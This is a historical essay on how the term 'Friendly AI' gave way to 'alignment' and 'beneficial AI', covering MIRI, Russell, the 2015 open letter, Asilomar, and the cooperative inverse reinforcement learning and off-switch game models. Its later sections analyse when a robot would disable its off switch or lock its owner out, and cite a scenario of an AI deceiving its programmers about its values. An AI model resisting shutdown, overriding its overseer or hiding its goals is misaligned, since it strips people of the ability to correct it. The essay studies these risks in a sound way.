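A version of Tarski's paradox shows how this helps. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If the system gave G a probability below 1, the rule would make it certain of that fact. G states that same fact, so the system would also have to give G a probability of 1, which is a contradiction. The system must therefore give G a probability of 1. It is then certain that G's probability is below 1, which is false, but it is also certain that the probability is above 0.9, above 0.99 and above every other fraction less than 1. Its error about its own probabilities is smaller than any amount it can express, so the paradox causes no further problem.

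The participants estimated that the week had produced enough work for one to three papers. MIRI thought it had produced what seemed to be the first definition of truth that a system could use to reason about itself. The team had not yet tried the method on Löb's theorem. A second workshop, with twelve participants, began in April 2013, and MIRI planned smaller ones at about $5,000 each. It wanted to learn quickly and cheaply how to produce this kind of research efficiently, and thought small workshops were better for that than hiring.

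This is real mathematics, and an AI that rewrites itself would need some reason to trust its successors. But the rule about G would work just as well for an AI whose goal was to harm people as for a Friendly one. MIRI had postponed the question of what an AI should value, so what it called "Friendly AI research" did not yet involve friendliness, even in Yudkowsky's technical sense. In its review of 2013, MIRI acknowledged that what counted as Friendly AI research was debatable.

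### What MIRI called the problem, document by document

Dated documents show when the institute's vocabulary changed. The table counts uses of terms in the documents up to April 2013. None of these documents contains "aligned" or "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's).

| Date | Document | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Singularity Institute, strategic plan | "Friendly AI" 7 times, once in a book title |
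| 6 December 2012 | MIRI, fundraising appeal | "Friendly AI" 5 times |
| December 2012 | Singularity Institute, newsletter | "Friendly AI" 7 times; "superintelligence" once, as the name of a wiki page |
| 30 January 2013 | MIRI, announcement of the new name | "Friendly AI" 0 times; "smarter-than-human intelligence" once |
| March 2013 | MIRI, newsletter | "Friendly AI" 0 times; "superintelligence" once, for Bostrom's coming book |
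| April 2013 | MIRI, strategy post | "Friendly AI" 7 times and "FAI" 18 times; "superintelligence" twice, both for Bostrom's book |
| February 2014 | MIRI, review of papers from 2013 | Titles with "Friendly AI" and with "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" |
| June 2014 | MIRI, strategic plan | "Friendly AI (FAI) technical research agenda" |
| December 2014 | Technical research agenda | "Superintelligent"; title begins *Aligning Superintelligence* |
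| March 2015 | MIRI, review of 2014 | "Technical research" |
| November 2016 | Siviq, tax return for 2015 | "AI alignment researchers"; an AI with "humane, stable goals" |

Only weeks after the March 2013 newsletter, MIRI's strategy post used the term "Friendly AI" or its abbreviation 25 times. The zero counts for the newsletter and the announcement therefore do not show that MIRI was dropping the term. The announcement was about the organisation and the newsletter was mostly about events, while the strategy post discussed the research.

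MIRI changed what it called its research in the second half of 2014. Until then it used overlapping terms. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), for example, lists Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article on Friendly AI beside a paper on AGI safety by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. In June, MIRI promised in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) to invest more in the "Friendly AI (FAI) technical research agenda". It left most public outreach to others, including Stuart Russell and the new Future of Life Institute, who would use their own terms.

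Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published the agenda that December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Its opening, reproduced in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, takes its definition of "superintelligent" from Bostrom's book of that year. The following March, MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) described the first goal of the June plan as increasing "technical research output".

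The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that the institute dropped "Friendly" from its mission statement in 2007, when it began to write of "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI. The version for 2010 to 2012 uses "safe" twice and still omits "Friendly". The word had been missing for about five years when the institute set up its fund for a Friendly AI team. In 2013 MIRI replaced the mission statement with a longer one about ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, which ends by allowing for MIRI to build such a machine itself "as necessary".

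## The objections to the name and the move to "alignment"

In June 2014 MIRI promised to invest more in its "Friendly AI (FAI) technical research agenda". That same month its director, Luke Muehlhauser, posted *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014) on his blog and on LessWrong, asking what else he could call the subject. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, his article with Bostrom, had been online since April at the latest, so he was criticising a term he had just used in a title.

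Muehlhauser wanted a short name for what MIRI's researchers study. "Friendly AI" was the most established one, and he granted that it had some advantages. But he thought it might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*, and that it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program".

### Muehlhauser's alternatives

He considered five replacements, all of them for AGI (artificial general intelligence).

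| Term | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI, or AGI safety | Easy to understand; people like being safe, and governments like to say they fund safety | AI researchers may feel accused of doing unsafe work; listeners may think the aim is impossible |
| High-assurance AGI | Engineers already use "high-assurance" for autopilots and Mars rovers, which they build from the ground up for strong guarantees | Nobody will believe that an AGI could be as dependable as the software that controls European trains |
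| AGI control, or superintelligence control | Suggests containment, which most people find more feasible | May sound like a defence of slavery for conscious robots |
| Ethical AGI | He gave no advantage | Sounds like philosophy, seems to assume that there are objective moral truths, and suggests that most of the work lies in choosing the goal |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical" | Sounds like cranks who write about niceness and do no mathematics |

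Muehlhauser had never heard a researcher take offence at "AGI safety", and people in ordinary AI research already used terms like "software system safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" without any trouble. He was more worried that researchers would call the project a pipe dream, because a machine more intelligent than people and able to invent its own technology doesn't sound like something anyone could make safe. He thought "high-assurance AGI" had the same problem in a worse form, since to him it sounded a bit like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord." He would reply that many things once looked impossible, and that the world was unlikely to promise never to build AGI just because it is hard to make safe, though he admitted that this was probably not very reassuring.

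His list of terms did not include "alignment." He settled on "AGI safety" as the one he disliked least, and said he wished he knew of a better one.

### What his readers thought

A commenter whom Muehlhauser addressed as Toby, presumably the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, called the term "something of an albatross around our necks". He talked to parts of the British government about the risks of AGI, and felt he could never say "friendly AI" to them without undermining his argument. Another reader found that people took the term to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders.

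Yudkowsky seems to have written the longest comment, since Muehlhauser's answer treats its writer as the person who picked the name. He criticized "safe AI" more than he defended "Friendly AI". He thought "safe" suggested that AIs are basically fine apart from some mysterious tendency to hurt people, and that the remedy is to add a conscience like Asimov's First Law of Robotics. He believed nearly all self-improving AIs would be indifferent to people and would use their atoms for something else, so the builders had to get the goals right from the ground up.

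He also thought "safe" was a word that opponents of technology use. If someone campaigns for safe nuclear power plants "instead of the nuclear plants we have now", engineers hear an accusation and then a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. Most of MIRI's supporters liked technology and believed that this kind of argument had already crippled nuclear power and drug development. He wrote that "Friendly AI" was meant "to just not sound like anything, more or less". He suggested that a replacement might come from Greek or Latin, and that "high-assurance AI" would at least be better than "safe AI". Someone proposed "Certus-AI", from a Latin word for dependable, but warned that it might remind people of "certifiable".

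Muehlhauser answered that "AGI safety" and "safe AGI" have different connotations. The security expert Bruce Schneier might never back something called "secure computing", because no computer is perfectly secure, but Schneier happily works in computer security. Muehlhauser also thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience. MIRI was short of brilliant researchers, he argued, and if it could attract them, money from technology enthusiasts would follow. It was hard to attract them with "a whimsical home-brewed term", especially alongside a tone that academics found shockingly arrogant and an apparent ignorance of related work.

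Some readers objected that safety is a different goal from Friendliness. An AI that is too stupid to be dangerous, or that is locked in a box, might be safe without being Friendly. One commenter thought "safe" usually means changing the status quo as little as possible. He expected governments and the rich to want the safest and most controlled AI, but he wanted one that would do better than humans at achieving human goals. These readers had a point, since the 2001 definition required an AI to benefit people as well as not harm them. "Secure AI" was no better as a name, because it suggests protection against hackers, and something secure can still be dangerous, such as a facility that holds nuclear bombs.

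People had already been uneasy about the name for several years. One reader had found a 2009 thread on the institute's mailing list that included the proposals "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "safely scalable AI". Another reader suggested "Human Compatible AGI", five years before Stuart Russell published his book *Human Compatible*.

### How "alignment" was chosen

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer, called the subject "the control problem", and the researcher Paul Christiano was already writing about "AI control". Wei Dai had objected to this wording on LessWrong while Bostrom was still writing the book. He pointed out that a perfectly controlled AI could be extremely dangerous, because most people aren't very altruistic or rational. He also thought "control" made the problem sound like aircraft flight control, which engineers can improve step by step, whereas he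 believed most of the difficulty was philosophical. The person he was arguing with, who knew the draft of Bostrom's book, replied that "Friendliness just sounds silly". That person thought "safe" was not ideal either, since builders can make a machine safe by limiting its abilities and so lose the benefits.

The usual account of what happened next relies on MIRI's memory of a private conversation with Russell. Rob Bensinger, writing online nearly a decade later about how MIRI's aims had changed, recalled that in 2014 MIRI and Russell were both looking for a new term because people were starting to take the field seriously. Both disliked "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both started to use it in public.

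The dates fit that account. On 14 November 2014, Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine*, on the website Edge, that a machine's utility function, its numerical ranking of outcomes, might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He also used the phrase "value alignment problem" in the essay. Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), reprinted the warning as a description of its own position. MIRI published *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* in December. In another reconstruction of the word's history, which mentions no conversation, Bensinger picked it up from Russell's essay. Both could be true, since Russell might easily have used the same phrase in print and in person.

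Russell gave his 2019 book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, so if he disliked that expression in 2014, he later changed his mind.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues credited Russell with coining the term "value alignment problem", but Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in a conference paper in 2002. Few people cited that paper, and Russell may not have known of it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the underlying worry in 1960, when he wrote that people who give their purposes to a machine they can't interfere with had better be quite sure they have given it the right ones.

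Arbital's article *AI alignment* explains why MIRI's circle liked the word. "Alignment" is meant to suggest pointing a rocket in a particular direction, which is part of the job of building one. "The control problem" sounds as though the rocket were already heading the wrong way and the crew had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" sounds like a separate subject from building AI, yet engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of how to build bridges that stay up. Yudkowsky had long made the same objection to adding a conscience to a finished machine. "Alignment" avoided that suggestion of an add-on, and also came fairly close to his ideal of a word that doesn't sound like anything.

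The old term took a while to disappear. In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reply defending the agenda still called the work "FAI research", although the document had adopted "alignment". Yudkowsky was still writing of "Unfriendly AI" in March 2016, in a debate on the economics site Econlib. He described a machine that would persuade its programmers it was "quite friendly" while giving no sign of its "value disalignment".

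Outsiders mostly learned the new word from Russell. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) described him as wanting machines to "remain aligned with human values". Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) credited him with the term but criticised the idea, arguing that a machine maximising any one specified value may sacrifice others that people care about.

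### What Russell and MIRI each meant

Russell used "value alignment" for a relation between a machine's objective and what people want. In an essay on Edge, he suggested that machines could learn human values by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means watching someone act and working out what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot learns this so that it can help its owner, and doesn't come to want coffee itself.

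Russell expected this to be difficult, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values vary from place to place. But he thought there was plenty of evidence to learn from, since writing and film record a great deal of human behaviour and what people think of it. He wanted the machine to start with very broad assumptions about what people might value and to be averse to risk, so that it would consult them at length before doing anything serious. In slides for a talk at a MIRI event, Russell added that a robot unsure of the human's true objective has a reason to let itself be switched off. The term has the same meaning in the abstract of a Future of Life Institute research grant, according to which improving a machine's decisions brings great benefits when its objective is aligned with human values and may make things worse when it isn't.

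MIRI's idea, as Bensinger described it, was to get good outcomes from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, including confining a machine or limiting its abilities. Suppose researchers seal an AI with bad goals in a room and use it only to answer chemistry questions whose answers they can check. The AI is misaligned by Russell's standard, but by Bensinger's, sealing it in the room may still help solve the alignment problem.

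Bensinger said the two sides had understood "Friendly AI" differently all along and only gradually noticed. He correctly pointed out that *Creating Friendly AI* had defined Friendliness by behaviour, regardless of how anyone achieved it. But Russell's reading was also reasonable. In 2001 Yudkowsky had told the *Wired* reporter that Friendliness is what the AI wants, and the institute had rejected reliance on outside safeguards in its introduction.

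### How the definition moved

The wording of MIRI's definitions also changed within a few years, and other people were using the word by then.

| Date | Source | What "aligned" or "alignment" means |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Russell | The machine's objective matches human values |
| December 2014 | MIRI's first agenda | A smarter-than-human system "reliably pursues beneficial goals" |
| July 2016 | MIRI's machine-learning agenda | The system is aligned with the interests of its operators |
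| Later 2010s | Arbital | The study of how to build advanced AI so that running it has good results in the real world |
| 2018 | Christiano | The AI is trying to do what its operator wants |

MIRI's 2014 definition is about goals, so it is closer to Russell's meaning than Bensinger's account suggests. Arbital's article was originally about "value alignment theory". Its editors later changed this to "AI alignment" and reserved "value alignment" for the narrower problem of matching an AI's preferences to people's.

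The change from "beneficial goals" to "the interests of its operators" matters because an AI that reliably finds dissidents for a secret police force serves its operators' interests but hardly benefits humanity. Bensinger explained that in practice MIRI had begun to use "aligned" to mean something like "aimable", because it now hoped to get an AI to complete a few specific tasks safely and leave the larger questions for later.

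Christiano's definition, which he later called *intent alignment*, is narrower because it concerns only what the AI is trying to do. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes you prefer them to oranges is still aligned in his sense, and better knowledge would fix the mistake. A similar mistake in a more important job might do terrible damage, so intent alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome even when the operator is a good person.

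A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, blamed Christiano for much of the confusion and wanted everyone to return to Arbital's broad definition. Christiano replied that MIRI had often used the word narrowly too, and quoted its 2014 agenda to prove it. He recalled that Bensinger had suggested "alignment" to him by email as a replacement for "AI control". Bensinger had explained it as what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem, the problem of getting an AI to serve the people who develop it. (The first is getting the developers to serve whoever sponsors them.)

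Christiano also thought the broad definition was "extremely bad", because almost everyone believes their work helps AI have good results. The definition would cover AI ethics, work on sharing the benefits fairly, and even making AI more powerful if that improved the outcome. He was right that such a wide term excludes very little, but "Friendly AI" had been just as wide. MIRI had wanted it wide so that researchers would keep thinking about the result rather than a narrower goal that might turn out to be irrelevant.

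The word "alignment" became popular at about the time Christiano narrowed its meaning. His blog was still called *AI Control* in 2016, but by 2018 he had renamed it *AI Alignment*. The researcher Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, the Alignment Forum opened that July, and OpenAI and DeepMind also adopted the word. Russell used it less consistently. He told Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that "values" had misled people into thinking he wanted to decide moral questions for everyone. He meant "values" in the technical sense of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", so he preferred to speak of human preferences.

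### Why people gave up the old name

The objection to how "Friendly AI" sounded has the most support in documents from the time. Readers raised it in 2012, when the institute was looking for a new name for itself, and Muehlhauser made it his main objection in 2014. But this evidence is mostly people predicting how others would react. Toby explained what he would never say to officials, and Muehlhauser called the term a non-starter for many influential people without naming one who had rejected it. MIRI conducted market research before renaming itself but never published it. Yudkowsky, who had the most experience using the term, still thought it was tolerable.

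A closely related explanation is that Muehlhauser wanted to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists, and here the later recollection agrees with the documents. Bensinger also remembered the change as a response to the field's growing respectability. This explains why MIRI wanted a different word but not why it chose "alignment", since Muehlhauser had concluded only months earlier that "AGI safety" was the best term available. Russell's support may be why it chose that word. MIRI had struggled for years to get academics' attention, and it could now share a term with the co-author of their standard textbook.

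The ambiguity of "Friendly AI" was a real problem, but it is a weak explanation for the change. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* collected definitions that didn't match in 2012, but Muehlhauser didn't mention ambiguity in his post, and "alignment" soon had at least as many meanings. If Bensinger is right, MIRI and Russell discovered that they had meant different things by "Friendly AI" only after they had replaced the term, so this can hardly have been their reason for replacing it.

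The idea of a benevolent ruler had some basis in the institute's writing. Even in 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom quoted Alan Turing's prediction that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", and discussed the risk of passing control of the future to them. But nobody in the naming discussion of June 2014 gave this as a reason to drop the term. C-3PO is a servant, and readers who misunderstood "Friendly AI" thought of companions and obedient machines. On LessWrong, one critic of the institute's plans said that "slave AI" would be more accurate. The idea of a ruler may have made the proposal less attractive, but there is little sign that it was why the name was dropped.

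MIRI's research aims also changed when it gave up on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a first AI. The documents suggest that this change had more to do with how MIRI later used "alignment" than with why it adopted the word. MIRI had already put off the question of what an AI should value in April 2013, but it kept calling its work Friendly AI research. In December 2014 it was using "alignment" but still wrote of "beneficial goals". Its definition of alignment did not mention operators until 2016.

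### Steering an AI and choosing its goals

In the 2020s, a critic of the new vocabulary polled Twitter users about what "AI alignment" meant. Respondents split about evenly between making AI good and making it do what someone intends. The critic proposed two separate terms: *aimability*, getting an AI to do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good, and *goalcraft*, the study of which goals would lead to the best outcomes. Using one word for both, the critic wrote, was like putting the engineers who design car engines in the same field as the programmers who write navigation software, and calling it "Gud Car Studies".

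The critic thought almost all technical alignment research was really about aimability. Aimability is easier to work on because a researcher can improve a test score and publish the result. Goalcraft had no name of its own, so it attracted few people, and unscrupulous people might end up choosing the goals. The critic partly blamed Yudkowsky, who had discouraged members of the SL4 mailing list from arguing about what the world should be like after the Singularity.

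Yudkowsky's older vocabulary allowed for this distinction. In 2004 he separated the structure of a Friendly AI from the question of what it should want, and in 2008 he distinguished technical from philosophical failure. The term "Friendly AI" covered both halves of the problem, just as "alignment" can. But the old name made it harder to forget about the goals, because nobody would call an obedient weapon Friendly, even though it could count as aligned under MIRI's 2016 definition.

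Others doubted that steering an AI could be kept separate from choosing its goals. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion pointed out that if researchers make only limited progress on steering, the choice of goals becomes entangled with it. A driver whose car can only turn left has to consider that when choosing a destination. MIRI had done something similar when it set aside CEV and took up the task of making two identical strawberries, a poor goal for civilisation but much easier to specify. The commenter still wanted people to work out the proposed goals in more detail, including CEV, Goertzel's Nanny AI and a "long reflection", in which humanity would take its time to decide what it wants.

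Bensinger saw an advantage in the narrow meaning of "alignment", because it makes clear that anyone who can steer an AI well enough to prevent a disaster can also use it to do harm. But he said Yudkowsky disliked the message it would send to young idealists, who might conclude that serious researchers just make AI useful to powerful people and that anyone who wants to do the right thing should go elsewhere. Bensinger suggested admitting that "alignment" refers to three overlapping projects: getting an AI to try to help its user, getting it to carry out a few very difficult tasks safely, and getting it to work out how to make the future good.

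Writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, raised a similar concern. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* starts by observing that most AI safety work tries to keep AI under human control, and that a great deal can still go wrong if this work succeeds. Davidson and his co-authors described one example in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Better control over AI would make the takeovers they described easier unless somebody also limits which goals the AI will accept.

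By 2026, works such as *Positive Alignment* and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* were again discussing what those goals should be, now under the name "alignment". Yudkowsky had framed the same question in 2004 as what a Friendly AI should want.

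## "Beneficial" and "human-compatible" AI

"Alignment" worked well as a name for technical research, but the Future of Life Institute wanted a phrase that people could support without knowing the research. The institute, a non-profit then run by volunteers and led by the physicist Max Tegmark, chose "beneficial". Russell used the same word, and in 2016 he added "human-compatible", which became the name of his research centre at Berkeley and later of his book.

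### The open letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The open letter that followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The letter's web page is dated 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015) had announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

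The letter is short and never mentions superintelligence. Its only reference to danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but does not specify who "we" are or whether we want good things.

More than 70 researchers had signed the open letter by the first day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The total has since reached 11,251. Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Goertzel and Yampolskiy all signed, so people who had disagreed for years about Friendly AI could endorse the new phrase. Muehlhauser also signed, seven months after complaining that "beneficial AGI" sounded like something cranks would say.

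Agreement of this kind is easy to reach, because hardly anyone favours harmful AI, but it helped to raise money. Four days after the letter came out, Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research grants, which the institute would distribute. Summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Grant Program* use both "robust and beneficial" and "AI alignment".

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of the research they wanted, many of which had nothing to do with superintelligence. They asked which jobs machines would take over first, whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war, and who would be liable for self-driving cars. They remarked that if such cars halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

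For computer scientists, they set out four problems:

- *Verification*: did I build the system right?
- *Validity*: did I build the right system?
- *Security*: how do I stop someone from tampering with it?
- *Control*: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

They listed the same four problems for the long term, when machines might outperform people at most mental work. They argued that the chance of such machines need only be non-negligible to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Their long-term section included several of MIRI's topics, such as systems that rewrite themselves and systems that accept being shut down, and discussed superintelligence last.

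By "robust" they meant that the benefits are guaranteed, and they admitted an obstacle to meeting this very high standard. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Engineers could prove that this robot follows its instructions perfectly, but not that it is beneficial, because nobody had formally defined "beneficial".

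### Asilomar and OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where the AI researchers' panel had met in 2009. Small groups looked for principles that everyone could accept, according to the institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter*. The conference produced the 23 statements of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which 5,720 people have signed. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, reproduces the principles.

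The first Asilomar principle is that AI research should aim for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence". Others deal with privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. "Value alignment" is the tenth, so at Asilomar alignment was one part of making AI beneficial. The last principle, which comes closest to Friendly AI, is that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all of humanity. Like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it relies on what people agree about, but it includes no procedure for finding that out.

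The participants wanted statements that everyone could accept, so they left some hard cases open. Under principle 10, a machine's goals should match human values, and under principle 16, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to it. The list doesn't specify what should happen when people make a choice that goes against those values.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter applied "value-aligned" to a group of people rather than a machine when OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

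In OpenAI's charter, "beneficial" is largely about who shares the gains, and the company has since put more weight on this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission and added five principles, including democratization and universal prosperity. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, safety and long-term risks were more prominent in 2018. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also calls for powerful systems to be "aligned with human intent". That alone wouldn't make them beneficial, since a system can follow its user's intentions and hurt everyone else.

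### Russell's definition and principles

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Russell, with a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*). Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that researchers there would train machines to understand what a person really wants, rather than rely only on their initial programming. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* quotes the centre's aim at launch as ensuring that AI systems are "beneficial to humans", so the two labels overlapped from the start.

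Russell also supplied the definition of "beneficial" that had been missing in 2015. In slides from a talk, Russell (2019) described people as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. AI researchers had applied the same standard to machines and then given them objectives to pursue, which Russell thought was the field's mistake. He called machines beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives".

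Russell's main example was social media. A program designed to maximise clicks can learn what people like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell pointed out that a program better at maximising clicks would make the outcome worse, so it would be less beneficial by his standard even though it was more intelligent by the old one.

Three principles follow from the definition. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, repeats them from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

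1. A machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

At Asilomar, Russell (2017) used "human values" where the book later used "human preferences". The principles are for designers, and the LessWrong post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* warns readers not to mistake them for laws to program into a robot. Under the first principle, a machine would value staying switched on only as a way to help somebody.

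### Learning from someone who wants to teach

Russell's group had put much of this into mathematics before the book came out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both receive the same reward,

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches what she does.

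In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, which is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the difference with an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no knowledge of her preferences would infer that she prefers staples, but not how slightly, and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values both about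 equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

The human teaches and the robot learns without either being programmed to, because both do better that way. Working out the best strategies is hard, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that one can treat the two players as a single decision-maker with incomplete information, which makes the calculation much easier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the best human strategy still involved teaching.

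The game has only one human, and the 2016 paper mentions groups with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. Russell's first principle covers everyone's preferences, so his approach eventually has to deal with people wanting different things, which is the problem CEV was meant to solve.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a robot would leave the switch alone. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

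A household robot might be deciding whether to clear out its owner's garage. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to her, and 0.4 to it being worth −20, because the boxes may contain family photographs. The owner knows what is in the boxes.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will stop the robot if the boxes contain photographs.

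Waiting is therefore 6 better than the next best choice. In general, if *U* is the value of the action and the human always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

min{ P(*U* > 0) × average gain when *U* > 0, P(*U* < 0) × average loss when *U* < 0 }

In this example, waiting beats switching off by 6 and beats acting by 8. The next table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain that the owner wants the garage cleared.

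| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain neither gains nor loses by waiting, as long as the owner never makes a mistake. But if she chooses wrongly one time in twenty, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. With the original uncertainty, the same error rate only lowers the value of waiting from 6 to 5.3, and the robot still waits.

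Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think a machine should always defer. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, since the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. They also found an exact rule for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of waiting = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

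Here *r* measures how much more willing the human becomes, on average, to let the robot proceed as the action gets better, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty and better human judgement favour waiting. If she presses the switch at random, *r* is zero, so the robot never gains by waiting and would treat her as a random hazard.

A designer could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. But this would also make the robot less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

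Later researchers dropped some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, gives a result that covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, with the robot's choice depending on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) assumed a human who reasons imperfectly and again found that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

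### The uncertain goals of 2001

Yudkowsky's external reference semantics of 2001, in which an AI treats its supergoals as uncertain guesses about Friendliness, rests on much the same idea. In both designs, the machine doesn't yet fully know its goal, so a person's correction is evidence about the goal rather than an obstacle to reaching it.

The Berkeley researchers turned this into a result that others could check. They calculated how much a correction is worth to the machine, and showed how the machine's certainty or human error can cancel that value. The robot in their game only has to find out what one person prefers, and it will help her even if she prefers something cruel, whereas Yudkowsky's AI had to find out what Friendliness is, including the reasons behind people's moral judgements.

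The documents do not show that the earlier design influenced the later one. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, does not cite *Creating Friendly AI*. It does discuss *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong that looked for a way to make an AI accept being switched off, and at best made it indifferent to shutdown. Russell also had a starting point of his own in his 1998 work on inferring rewards from behaviour, published two years before Friendly AI had a name. He knew some of Yudkowsky's later work, which he and Norvig had summarised in their textbook, so some influence is possible, but the two could also have arrived at the idea separately.

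### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that keeps learning about people will become more certain of what they want, so it will have less reason to defer to them. A superintelligence might learn almost everything it can from human behaviour and then have no reason to let people switch it off. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised a version of it. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. The robot in the garage could lock its owner out and look in the boxes, which would be worth 6, the same as waiting for her. If she makes a mistake one time in twenty, looking in the boxes is worth more than waiting.

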